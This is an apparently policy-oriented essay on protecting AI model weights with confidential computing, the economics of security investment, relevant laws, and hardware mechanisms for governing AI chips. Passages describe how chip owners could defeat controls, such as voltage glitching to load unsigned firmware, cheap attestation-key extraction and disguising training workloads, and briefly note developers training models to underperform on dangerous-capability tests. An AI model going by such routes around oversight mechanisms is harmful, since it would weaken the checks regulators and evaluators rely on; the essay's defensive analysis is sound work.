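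Products that focus on protecting weights, such as Confidential Bare Metal and OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, are newer. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says today's confidential AI "protects the customer from the model", while his company's standard protects the model from the customer. Gemini, SpaceXAI's models and Deepgram's speech models are mixed cases, because both the model owner and the customer have secrets to protect.

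Many banks, hospitals and software companies have confidential data to protect, but each may need only a few GPUs. The few AI developers whose weights a state might try to steal may each rent thousands. One contract with an AI developer could therefore be worth more to a provider than the steady income from these smaller orders.

The same hardware can protect user data and model weights, so a provider that has built a service for user data has already paid for much of what weight protection needs, including confidential virtual machines, attestation and trained staff. It would still have to let the model owner control key release, keep other customers off the machine, and perhaps limit outgoing data. A single contract with an AI developer may be enough to justify this extra cost. A provider that built everything only for AI developers would need a much larger commitment from them.

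### Working the formula with illustrative numbers

Suppose a neocloud rents out 1,000 GPUs with confidential computing for a year. The figures here are invented to show how the calculation works.

- A GPU rents for $3 an hour and costs $0.60 an hour to run, leaving a margin of $2.40.
- Engineers, audits and support cost $5 million a year.
- The provider has a 1 percent chance each year of an incident that would cost it $100 million, and the protection halves this chance. A is therefore $0.5 million.
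- The provider keeps 50 more GPUs as spares, because customers accept only machines that they have approved in advance.

The result depends mostly on whether the GPUs would otherwise be idle. If they would, each new customer brings in the full margin, and the spares cost almost nothing because nobody else wanted them. If the provider is already full, each new customer replaces another, and M is only the extra price the new customer pays, assumed in the table to be 5 percent, or $0.15 an hour.

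| Yearly amount | GPUs otherwise idle | GPUs otherwise rented |
|---|---|---|
| M, margin from new customers | $21.02 million | $1.31 million |
| A, avoided losses | $0.50 million | $0.50 million |
| E, engineering | −$5.00 million | −$5.00 million |
| C, lost capacity | $0 | −$1.05 million |
| Net gain | $16.52 million | −$4.24 million |

The provider with idle machines should build the protection, but the one with no idle machines should build it only if it can charge more. That provider would need an extra $0.63 an hour, or 21 percent of the rental price, to break even. A surcharge like Google's, $0.98 an hour for an H100, would turn its loss into a gain of about $3 million. Customers might refuse to pay the surcharge, though, since they also need extra machines to make up for the slowdown.

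The idle case generously assumes that none of the customers would have come without the protection. If only 20 percent of the rentals depended on it, M would fall to $4.2 million and the provider would lose about $0.3 million. The break-even share is about 21 percent. A sales team that credits every confidential contract to the feature could easily miss such a loss.

Market conditions differ from place to place. In Mediafax's *Cererea pentru inteligență artificială a explodat, dar banii și energia nu ajung*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says demand for neoclouds is extraordinarily high and that their main problem is a lack of capital. He sells chips to these companies, so he has reason to be optimistic, but a neocloud in that position is closer to having all its machines rented. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* describes falling prices for rented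 GPUs in some regions, where providers are more likely to have idle machines.

C also depends on how the provider charges. A customer who rents by the hour bears the slowdown and may rent more machines because of it. A company that charges for each answer or token, as many AI services do, absorbs the loss itself. If such a company spends $20 million a year on computing, a 5 percent drop in throughput costs it about $1.05 million. At the 2 percent loss implied by the best result in NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the cost would be about $0.41 million. If each extra customer brings in $200,000 after computing costs, the company would need six more customers to cover the 5 percent loss and three to cover the 2 percent loss, not counting its engineers' pay.

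A provider should also repeat the calculation as its rivals catch up. Once they all offer confidential computing, it will attract fewer new customers, but a provider without it may start losing existing ones. To test demand, the provider could first offer the feature on a few servers and ask interested customers to sign contracts that depend on it. Signed contracts would give a much better estimate of M than a survey, especially if the provider also asked what each customer would do without the feature.

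## Where the commercial incentive falls short and what could make up the difference

A cloud provider that follows the formula net gain = M + A − E − C stops improving its security once another dollar of spending earns or saves it less than a dollar. It may stop well before the security is good enough for everyone else, because the formula leaves out people who have no contract with the provider but would suffer if someone misused a stolen model. Better security also earns the provider more only if customers can recognise it, which they often can't.

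### Harm to people outside the contract

Suppose a criminal group steals a model, strips out its safeguards and uses it to help design a biological weapon. The model owner loses revenue, and the cloud provider may have to compensate the owner. The two companies can allow for these losses in their contract. The people injured by the weapon had no part in that contract, and most of their losses will never appear in either company's accounts.

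Economists call this kind of cost an externality. Anderson and Moore, who study the economics of computer security, compare insecure computers to air pollution, because the people who connect them to the internet don't bear all the consequences. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warned that externalities may lead rational companies to spend too little on cybersecurity. In Nevo's AI example, a foreign state plants a backdoor in a company's system for use in a future war, and the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime.

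### Adding the public loss to the formula

To count these people, the formula needs one more term, H, the public loss that the protection prevents each year:

net gain to society = M + A + H − E − C

M may be slightly too high, because winning a customer from a rival benefits the provider but not society. I don't adjust for this in the example.

The neocloud in the earlier example rents out 1,000 GPUs and spends $5 million a year on confidential computing, which cuts the yearly chance of a costly incident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Suppose the incident is the theft of a dangerous model. It costs the provider $100 million, as before, and costs outsiders $10 billion on average, perhaps because one theft in ten leads to $100 billion of harm. These figures are invented too. H is therefore 0.5 percent of $10 billion, or $50 million a year. If all the provider's GPUs would otherwise be rented,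 it loses $4.24 million a year by offering the protection, while society as a whole gains $45.76 million.

The provider could also spend more, for example on guards, inspections and outside testing. Suppose each additional $5 million a year halves the remaining chance of theft but brings in no new customers, because buyers can't see the difference.

| Yearly spending rises | Chance of theft falls | Provider's loss avoided | Public loss avoided |
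|---|---|---|---|
| From $5 million to $10 million | From 0.5% to 0.25% | $0.25 million | $25 million |
| From $10 million to $15 million | From 0.25% to 0.125% | $0.13 million | $12.5 million |
| From $15 million to $20 million | From 0.125% to 0.063% | $0.06 million | $6.3 million |
| From $20 million to $25 million | From 0.063% to 0.031% | $0.03 million | $3.1 million |

Each row costs $5 million, so the provider stops at $5 million a year, while the best level for society is $20 million. In general, if q(s) is the chance of theft when the provider spends s, L is its own loss and D is the damage to outsiders, the provider stops where −q′(s) × L = 1. The best level for society is where −q′(s) × (L + D) = 1. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015) includes a paper that similarly adds externalities to the Gordon–Loeb model, a standard model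 of how much a company should spend on security.

A provider with idle GPUs could afford the $20 million, but its yearly gain would fall from $16.52 million to $1.96 million. A rival that spent only $5 million would have $14.6 million more for lower prices or more chips. Nevo calls this a race to the bottom and sees the same pressure among AI developers, who fall behind if they invest heavily in security and their competitors don't.

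The result depends on D, which nobody knows well. If D were $1 billion instead of $10 billion, spending more than $5 million would not be worthwhile. If it were $20 billion, the best level would be $25 million. Doubling the damage moves the best level by only one row, because each row has half the risk of the one before.

### Why weak products can sell as well as strong ones

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used the example of used cars to explain how good products can disappear from a market when only the sellers know which ones are good. Ross Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, used a simple version of it to explain why bad security products drive out good ones. In his version, 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones $1,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only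 bad cars remain, and the price falls to $1,000.

Akerlof's own model has a worse outcome. Car quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 2, an owner values a car at x, and a buyer would value it at 1.5x. At a price p, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer would value that average car at 0.75p, which is less than the price. Nobody buys at any price, even though every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner.

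In the neocloud example, raising security spending from $5 million to $20 million a year would cost $1.71 per GPU-hour. To cover that, the provider would have to raise its rental price from $3 to $4.71 for a service that looks the same in marketing material. Anderson and Moore observe that most users can't tell good security from bad, so developers get no reward for strengthening their code.

Attestation makes it hard for a provider to sell an ordinary GPU as a confidential one. But customers can't use it to check who can open the server, who handled the processor before they rented it, or whether the guards do their job. Akerlof's argument about used cars applies best to these things, because the provider knows much more about them than its customers do.

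The "market for lemons" argument, which assumes that sellers know more than buyers, applies less well to flaws that nobody has found yet. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objects that sellers of security are as badly informed as buyers, and suggests the name "Market for Silver Bullets" instead. The post cites a Forrester survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, even though the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. If sellers don't know about the flaws either, forcing them to disclose what they know won't be enough, and someone has to pay researchers to attack the products.

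### How each supplier can leave the weakest part to another

Anderson expects trouble wherever the party that could protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails. Protecting model weights involves at least three parties. Chip makers could encrypt memory more strongly, but Intel and AMD leave defence against physical attacks to the data centre. Cloud providers can hire guards but can't fix flaws in the chip. Model owners bear the loss if their weights are stolen, and their own mistakes in releasing keys can undo the protection the other two provide.

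Suppose a thief can succeed through any one of the three, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. The chance that at least one fails is about 3 percent. If the chip maker's part becomes ten times safer, that chance falls only to about 2.1 percent. The chip maker would pay for the whole improvement, but the customer would still face most of the risk and might not pay much more for the chip.

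Anderson also explains why platform makers tend to pass security work on to users. A company that wants its platform to become the standard has to please the developers who write software for it, and strict security makes their work harder. This may partly explain why confidential mode is optional on Nvidia's GPUs and why customers have to build so much of the key-release system themselves. The slowdown from confidential mode is another good reason to make it optional.

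### Why ordinary customers won't pay for defence against states

A surcharge like Google's, $0.98 an hour for an H100, would bring in about $8.6 million a year from all 1,000 of the neocloud's GPUs. The SL5 draft assumes an attacker who may spend up to $1 billion on one operation. Hospitals and software companies have little reason to pay for protection against such an attacker, because a state is unlikely to spend that much to steal their data. The few customers who need that protection would have to pay nearly all of its cost.

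Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, though some of this would pay for things that any large data centre needs. The facilities would also require some things that money can't buy. The US government has chosen not to share some of the technology it has developed to protect chips against tampering. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

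Thiergart and colleagues warn that developers have to approach chip makers while a chip's architecture can still be changed, years before they can use the chip. A developer would therefore have to pay for SL5 features before it knew whether a state would target its future models. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if someone has already done the hardware work that takes longer.

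### The case for relying on competition

A sceptic could reply that the market for protecting frontier weights is very different from the market for used cars. Only a handful of developers need the strongest protection. They rent thousands of GPUs at a time, employ experienced security teams, and can insist on inspecting a provider's buildings before they sign. Apple did something similar when it made Google record every piece of hardware and let outside researchers examine the machines. These developers are also repeat customers, and Akerlof noted that customers can punish a brand that disappoints them by buying less from it later.

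Developers themselves stand to lose an enormous amount if their weights are stolen, and that amount is growing. Thiergart and colleagues expect that a developer close to automating AI research will get more of a model's economic value from using it internally than from selling access. A thief would then take the developer's lead over its rivals as well as its product.

Suppose the developer in the spending example runs its own servers, faces the risks in the table, and would lose $10 billion from a theft. It would spend $20 million a year on security out of self-interest. If the theft also cost the public $10 billion, the best level of spending for society would rise only to $25 million. So if developers' losses really are this large, self-interest alone would lead them to spend most of that amount.

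This argument is good for threats from criminals and dishonest staff, but much weaker for threats from states. Big buyers can write the guards and inspections into a contract, but they can't make a chip maker redesign its memory encryption quickly, and they have few other suppliers. Expert buyers may also be wrong about how secure they are, as the Forrester survey suggests. And a company can't lose more than it is worth, so harm beyond that point doesn't affect its decisions, however well informed it is.

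Developers' published commitments also give some reason for doubt. Nevo points out that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event, and that OpenAI committed to no specific security level for comparable models. Both companies may have revised these policies since, and a company can do more than it promises. Even so, SL2 isn't meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders, so these commitments fall well below what the companies' own potential losses seem to justify.

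### Independent testing and open specifications

The cheapest remedy is to make quality visible to buyers. Lecture notes from MIT describe the "full disclosure principle" as roughly the inverse of the lemons problem. If sellers can prove their quality, the one with the highest quality will do so to stand out from the average. The next best then does the same, and so on, until buyers assume that any seller who offers no proof is hiding poor quality. This works only if the proof is credible and cheap enough to obtain.

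An evaluation's credibility depends on who pays the tester. Anderson contrasts two schemes. Under the US government's Orange Book, the government evaluated products it meant to use. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor chooses and pays a commercial laboratory, so it has reason to look for the one that asks the fewest questions. In the half-dozen or so disputed cases Anderson worked on, the Common Criteria approach never proved satisfactory. Anderson and Moore add that some evaluation schemes are so badly run that approved products are less secure than products chosen at random. Model owners would do better to hire the testers jointly, or let a government laboratory do the testing, and to require providers to publish the results.

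As of October 2026, nobody has assembled a scheme that buyers can rely on, although the pieces exist, including academic attacks on the chips, OPAQUE's open specification and unfinished standards for SL3 and SL5. A company that rents servers still has to ask its own questions and judge the answers.

### Government purchasing and public funding

A government is a large customer, so it can create demand for security by refusing to buy less secure services. Nevo cites figures showing that the value of AI-related US federal contracts grew by almost 1,200 percent in the year to August 2023, to $4.6 billion. If agencies required attested hardware for sensitive work, providers could spread the cost of building it over their other customers too. NIST's draft guidance may lead to such a rule, but it doesn't bind a provider that sells only to private companies.

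Governments can also offer incentives that cost them little. Thiergart suggests giving developers cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations if they reach a certain security level. Developers want new data centres quickly, so these benefits could be worth more to them than a modest subsidy. The government would first need a reliable way to check that developers had reached the level, or it would be rewarding them for paperwork instead of actual security.

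Nevo's proposed sprint towards SL5 goes much further. The White House would coordinate defence, intelligence, energy and science agencies over two to three years, with work on hardware, software, staff, buildings and shared security operations. The hardware part addresses the gaps in commercial chips most directly:

- The government would license or release some of its tamper-protection technology and help companies build it into ordinary chip designs.
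- Public laboratories would provide equipment for testing AI hardware against physical and side-channel attacks.
- Research agencies would fund confidential computing that resists such attacks, and take it far enough for companies to develop into products.

The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would then build small pilot sites that can run models but not train them from scratch. A pilot could serve government customers and also take in a model found to be dangerous only after it was trained. Full-scale sites would follow if the pilots worked. The government would own them and private partners would help operate them, as at the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Intelligence and military agencies would test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with methods that commercial testers can't match.

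The hardware research and the pilots look like the best value. They would be useful even if nobody built a full-scale site, and no single company has enough reason to fund them. The full-scale sites are a harder decision because they could cost tens of billions of dollars, and the chips and models they were designed for could change before they open. Developers would also have to trust the government that owned the site. The sprint is still a proposal, with no established public funding for it as a whole.

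### Making someone pay for the harm

Liability makes a company bear losses that would otherwise fall on the public. Anderson gives the example of disputed cash machine withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer. Banks in those three countries became careless, and fraud became widespread. US banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

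*Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada paper, reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. Clients can't observe how much a firm spends on security, so firms spend too little. A regulator can correct this by setting a minimum level of spending or by shifting the losses from clients to firms.

Catastrophic harm is a harder case than bank fraud. If the neocloud had to pay the whole $10 billion, it would choose to spend $20 million a year. But if it owned only $1 billion, it could lose no more than that, and it would go back to spending $5 million, because the next $5 million would save it only $2.5 million. Victims would also have to show which theft led to their injury and whether the chip maker, the cloud or the model owner was at fault. Compulsory insurance could help cover damages that exceed the neocloud's assets, but a flaw in one popular chip could produce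 claims from many customers at once, and insurers find that kind of risk hardest to cover.

Contracts are the practical option for now. A model owner can demand compensation if the provider breaks specific promises, such as keeping records of who opened a server. This protects the owner and gives the provider a reason to keep its promises, but it gives the public no claim of its own.

### What the law requires for weights

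California and New York have passed laws that mention model weights, and the EU has published a code of practice. None of them creates a general duty to protect weights with hardware.

| | What it covers | Hardware protection | Enforcement | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights | Not required | Up to $1 million per violation | Enacted in September 2025 |
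| New York's RAISE Act | The framework must cover security for unreleased weights, as in California | The clause on weights names none | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | How developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can meet their safety and security obligations | No general duty, because signing is voluntary | Through the EU's AI Act | Published in July 2025 |

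*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) applies this duty to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each company chooses its own security practices, and the law penalizes it for breaking its published framework or making false statements about it. This makes promises more reliable, but it also gives a cautious company a reason to promise little. A company may leave out details to protect its security, so outsiders may not learn whether it uses confidential computing. The law also doesn't define "unreleased", which leaves some doubt about whether the term covers a model that customers can use online but can't download.

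SB 53 requires a company to report the theft of weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If a state stole a model and studied it quietly, the company would not have to report it, although this is the theft that SL5 is meant to stop. This is a serious omission, because early reports would help other developers look for the same attacker.

One response to the race to the bottom is California's SB 53, which turns developers' voluntary commitments into duties to create a level playing field, according to the office of the senator who wrote it. The law requires companies to keep their promises but sets no minimum level of protection, so a company can still save money by promising less than its rivals.

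New York's law is similar because the state rewrote it to match California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the same duty to describe security for unreleased weights, and BillTrack50 gives the penalties in its summary of the amending bill. The main difference may be the regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the Department of Financial Services, which has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, will have broad power to write rules. It might use that power to set more specific security requirements.

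In Europe, the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU's term for the potential to cause large-scale harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models. A developer that signs should check its security measures against the way it stores and runs weights. The code is only one way to comply with the AI Act, so it can't oblige every developer to use a TEE.

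A hardware requirement could still enter the law through technical standards. SB 53 requires each framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If NIST or another body adopted a standard that called for confidential computing, a large developer would have to explain publicly how it approaches that standard, though it could decline to follow it. SB 53's duties fall only on developers, so a cloud provider that only hosts other companies' models, or a chip maker that excludes physical attacks from its threat model, would have no new obligation unless a customer wrote one into a contract.

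## Adapting the same features to govern how chips are used

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both single out AI models by how many operations their training took, but regulators have to rely on developers to report that number accurately. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical way to check it. Confidential computing might provide one, since a regulator could read the same signed reports that a model owner checks before releasing a key. Key release and signed firmware could also stop a chip from doing work that a regulator has not allowed.

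Two reports from January 2024 set out most of these ideas. *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed attestation of AI workloads and operating licences for chips. In a RAND working paper, Kulp and colleagues proposed chips that need a renewable licence, and chips that can connect at full speed only to a fixed group of other chips. They wanted chips with such features to qualify for exemption from US export controls, which would give chip makers a commercial reason to build them.

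### Testing a secret model with secret questions

When an outside evaluator tests an unreleased model, one side usually has to take a risk. The developer can hand over the weights, which the evaluator might leak. Or the evaluator can send its questions through the developer's interface, which would let the developer train its next model to do well on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this a mutual privacy problem.

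A TEE can protect both sides. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 secret biology questions with known answers, and a developer has a secret model with a trillion one-byte weights. The following steps are adapted from a 2024 pilot by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*:

1. Each side publishes a fake version of its secret. The developer offers a dummy model with the same interface, and the evaluator offers a few invented questions in the same format.
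2. The evaluator writes a test program using the fakes. It submits the program with rules on what the program may read, what it may output and when it may run.
3. Both sides read the program and sign it. The developer checks that it can't output weights, and the evaluator checks that it doesn't save the questions anywhere.
4. A TEE loads the signed program, and each side checks the attestation.
5. Each side encrypts its real secret so that only this TEE can read it, and sends it.
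6. The program asks the questions, marks the answers and releases the score. The TEE then shuts down and erases what is left.

If the model gets 620 questions right, both sides learn only that number. A whole number from 0 to 1,000 carries less than 10 bits of information, while the weights contain 8 trillion bits. An evaluator may also want to read the answers, which at 2 KB each total 2 MB, or two-millionths of the size of the weights file. The developer should still limit the number of runs, because a flaw in the program could let an evaluator extract a little more information each time.

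Trask and colleagues ran their pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, on an H100 and an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud. It tested the procedure without risking real secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes. The transfer and computation took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The evaluator could see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

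In a pilot in August 2026, both the model weights and the test prompts were real secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluation organisation AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts, inside GPU enclaves on Google Cloud. OpenMined, a non-profit that makes the PySyft software used in both pilots, and Google DeepMind (2026) both say that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses. The pilot shows that a large developer will put a commercial model through the procedure, but both accounts come from participants, so they aren't independent evidence that the protection would resist an attack. NIST is also working with OpenMined on such evaluations, partly to inform voluntary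 standards.

Google owned the model and ran the cloud, so the evaluators depended on hardware to hide their questions from the company that physically held the machine. Commercial TEEs are not guaranteed to resist physical attack. Evaluators who don't accept that risk could ask for the test to run in a third company's cloud, which the design permits.

A regulator would also need to know that the developer had submitted the model it actually sells and not a weaker one. The TEE could attest to a hash of the weights it tested, and the servers that answer customers could attest to the same hash. It would be harder to establish that the developer hadn't trained the model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Keeping the test questions secret makes such training more difficult, but attestation doesn't rule it out. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees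 for AI Compute*, call this a very difficult open problem.

### Reporting how much computation went into training

A regulator may also want to know how a developer trained its model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) outlines a way to report the amount of computation used. A meter in the chip counts clock cycles or measures work in some other way, a TEE collects the readings, and the chip signs them as it would an attestation.

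A frontier training run would produce readings from thousands of chips, and the full list could reveal the developer's methods. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose combining the readings into *receipts*. Suppose three groups of chips contribute 3 × 10²⁵, 2 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵ operations to a model. The chips add these up to 9 × 10²⁵, but the receipt they sign shows the regulator only that the total is below 10²⁶, the threshold in SB 53.

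A developer could also use receipts to show that it has not secretly trained a larger model. It would account for all the work its chips could have done, including during idle time. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second have a capacity of about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If the receipts leave 5 percent of this capacity unexplained, the developer would need more than six years to complete a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations. With 200,000 chips and the same 5 percent unexplained, it would need about four months. Large developers would therefore have to leave a much smaller share unexplained.

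Some of the technology for this exists. Nvidia's GPUs already count their operations, but the H100's confidential mode turns these counters off for security. A governance version would need a counter that only the chip's root of trust can read. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are working on signed records of how a model was trained. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the processor and GPU sign a temporary key and a record of the software that the machine loads at the start. The temporary key then signs all the code and data the machine loads later. An auditor with the full logs can check them against these signatures.

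Other methods need less from the chip. Ansari describes a proposal by Shavit in which firmware saves hashes of the weights at intervals during training. Inspectors later rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of training and check that each leads from one saved state to the next. Cloud providers could also classify workloads from power use and network traffic. In one study, classifiers recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who try to disguise their work.

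Even an accurate count of computation can miss models that a regulator cares about. A developer can train a large model, never release it, and distil it into a smaller one that falls below the threshold. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used in the original training, and a model can also become more capable by computing for longer when it answers. Ansari concludes that regulators would have to keep adjusting their thresholds and eventually add tests of what models can do.

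### Releasing the key only with a regulator's approval

A regulator could take part in key release if the owner split the key in two. The owner picks a random number R of the same length as the key K, gives R to the regulator, keeps K − R, and deletes K. The subtraction wraps around, like hours on a clock, so neither number alone reveals anything about K. To start the model, each party checks the attestation and sends its part to the TEE, where the loader adds the two parts to recover K and decrypts the weights.

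The regulator can make its approval depend on the program, for example by accepting only a loader that includes a filter for questions about weapons. It could withdraw approval from a running model only if the loader had to renew its permission regularly. With daily renewal, the model could run for up to a day after the regulator withdrew approval.

Most of the components needed for this exist, but it can restrict only companies that have never held the decrypted weights, such as a cloud provider or a bank with the model on its premises. The developer can encrypt its own copy under a new key and run the model without anyone's approval. Restricting the developer too would require chips that encrypt a model as they train it and release it only to other approved chips. Petrie and colleagues call this controlled deployment, and no current chip enforces it.

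This licence would give the regulator a lot of power. An official could refuse to approve a critic's model, or a government could demand favours in return for its signature. If the model ran abroad, the host would need another state's permission to use machines it had paid for. Ansari expects states that import chips to resist this, and doubts that better engineering alone would overcome their objections.

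Sharing the power among several governments would help. With *threshold secret sharing*, a key can be split among three parties so that any two can recover it. Suppose the key is 7. The owner chooses a line whose height is 7 at x = 0, such as f(x) = 7 + 3x, and gives the three parties its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two parties can work out the line from their points and so find the key, but one party alone learns nothing about it, because a line from any starting height could pass through a single point. Real systems use much larger numbers, arithmetic that wraps around, and a curve with more bends if more parties must agree.

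The number of signatures required also affects reliability. Suppose five governments each run a signing service that works 99 percent of the time, and the services fail independently. If a licence needs all five signatures, the system is unavailable about 18 days a year, and any one government can block a model. If any three signatures are enough, the system is unavailable about five minutes a year, and it takes three governments to block a model. However, three governments could also approve a model that the other two considered dangerous.

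Ansari found no prototype in which several parties must approve a training run before it starts, and rates the idea as speculative. Open questions include who would choose these parties and what should happen if one doesn't reply.

### Permissions that expire inside the chip

Key release controls one model. A licence in the chip's firmware could control everything the chip does. In RAND's proposal, called offline licensing, the chip has to obtain permission for a certain amount of work and slows down or stops when it has used that up. O'Gara and colleagues describe how this could work:

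1. The regulator writes a licence containing the chip's identity number, a serial number and an allowance, and signs it.
2. The chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that nobody can change. It also checks that the licence carries its own identity number, so that an owner can't use one licence for many chips.
3. The chip rejects any serial number that isn't higher than the last one it accepted, which prevents the owner from reusing an old licence.
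4. A meter subtracts from the allowance as the chip works. When nothing is left, the firmware throttles the chip.

A licence could allow a chip to run for a set number of clock cycles. A chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second uses about 3.9 × 10¹⁵ cycles in 30 days of continuous work, so a monthly licence would allow roughly that number. In RAND's version, a chip without a licence falls to 1 percent of its normal performance. Intel already sells Intel On Demand, which uses licences to unlock features of its processors.

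A chip's owner controls which messages reach it, so the owner could block a "stop" command from a regulator. With an expiring licence, blocking messages only makes the chip stop sooner.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that new firmware could add licensing to existing accelerators. Signature checks and rollback protection would stop the owner from replacing that firmware. The chip maker would have to cooperate, and each owner would have to install the update, though a chip that already runs well on the old firmware has no technical need for it. An owner with physical access could also try *voltage glitching*, which briefly disturbs the power supply at the moment the chip checks the signature. A chip without protection against this can accept unsigned firmware.

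A more robust option is to build the licence check into the chip's circuits. Ansari describes a design by Petrie with about 10,000 small security blocks spread across the chip, each controlling some essential logic. An attacker would have to defeat many of them. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 percent. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a block that must also resist glitching and side-channel attacks.

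A licensing system would create new ways for a data centre to fail. An outage at the licensing authority could stop chips used by hospitals as well as those used by a rogue developer. A thief who stole the authority's signing key could issue unlimited licences, and every chip with the matching public key in permanent memory would accept them. Petrie and colleagues propose a *baseline ruleset*, a short list of uses that a chip always permits, such as work on a small cluster or running a model that regulators have declared safe. This would limit the damage from an outage and the power of whoever issues the licences. But a mistake in the baseline would be hard to correct, because the authority is not supposed to be able to change it.

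### Limiting which chips can work together

Frontier training needs thousands of chips that exchange data quickly, so a regulator might limit the size of clusters rather than restrict single chips. RAND's *fixed set* ties a group of chips together at assembly, so that they communicate at full speed with one another but slowly with everything else. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an *adjustable cap*, in which each chip checks the cryptographic identity of its neighbours and connects to no more chips than its licence allows. The fixed set is simpler, but chips fail regularly in large clusters, and it is difficult to replace one without opening a loophole.

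The encryption that Nvidia added between Blackwell GPUs for confidential computing could help enforce either limit. If a chip encrypts everything it sends, it can work only with chips that have the key. Whoever distributes the keys therefore decides how large the cluster can be, but the firmware that would give a regulator this decision doesn't exist.

Better training methods may make limits on the connections between chips ineffective. CNAS discusses a possible limit of 1 GB per second on traffic leaving a group of chips. At that speed, the 140 GB of corrections from one round of training a 70-billion-weight model would take 140 seconds to send. If the chips exchanged corrections after every 15 seconds of computation, training would run about ten times slower. But the chips that trained INTELLECT-1, which were spread across several continents, exchanged data only once every 38 minutes. At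 that interval, a 140-second transfer would add only 6 percent to the training time. According to Ansari, developers have trained models of up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. It isn't clear that these methods can train frontier models, but a limit on connections would take years to deploy, which makes it look like a poor choice.

### When the chip's owner is the attacker

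Confidential computing normally serves people who want it to work. The model owner wants to keep its weights secret, and the cloud provider wants to keep its customers, so neither gains by breaking the protection. But when a chip reports on its owner or restricts what the owner can do, the owner may gain a great deal if the mechanism fails. The owner also has the chip in its own building for years, controls the guards and cameras there, and can buy spare chips to practise attacks on.

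O'Gara and colleagues take a scale of three situations from the CNAS report. In a *minimally adversarial* one, the owner spends little on cheating and badly wants to avoid being caught, like a company under domestic regulation. In a *covertly adversarial* one, the owner will spend heavily but still wants to avoid detection, like a state that has signed a treaty and intends to break it. In an *openly adversarial* one, the owner doesn't care who finds out, like a smuggler or a state that has left the treaty.

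Present chips may be secure enough for the minimally adversarial case, because a cloud company that attached an interposer to its own servers to forge reports for a regulator would risk prosecution or exposure by its staff. They are not secure enough against a state. Researchers have extracted attestation keys with equipment costing under $1,000, and Kulp and colleagues at RAND state that the H100's security features don't protect the GPU's own operation from physical attack.

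A mechanism needs more protection when the owner can defeat it by breaking fewer chips. Suppose a state has 10,000 chips and tampers with 1,000 of them to hide a training run. If tampering leaves visible damage, inspectors who examine 30 chips at random have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the state alters only 100 chips, inspectors need to examine about 300 for a 95 percent chance. If it alters only one, inspecting 300 gives them only a 3 percent chance of finding it.

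One altered chip barely affects a count of operations, but it can leak an entire model. Petrie and Aarne therefore conclude that a *tamper-evident* enclosure, which shows signs of opening, is enough for checking past use. Enforcing promises about future use requires a *tamper-responsive* enclosure, which disables the chip before an attacker can bypass the controls. Otherwise a state could leave a treaty, remove the controls and keep using the chips. Weights need an enclosure that erases them, because discovering the tampering later doesn't undo the theft.

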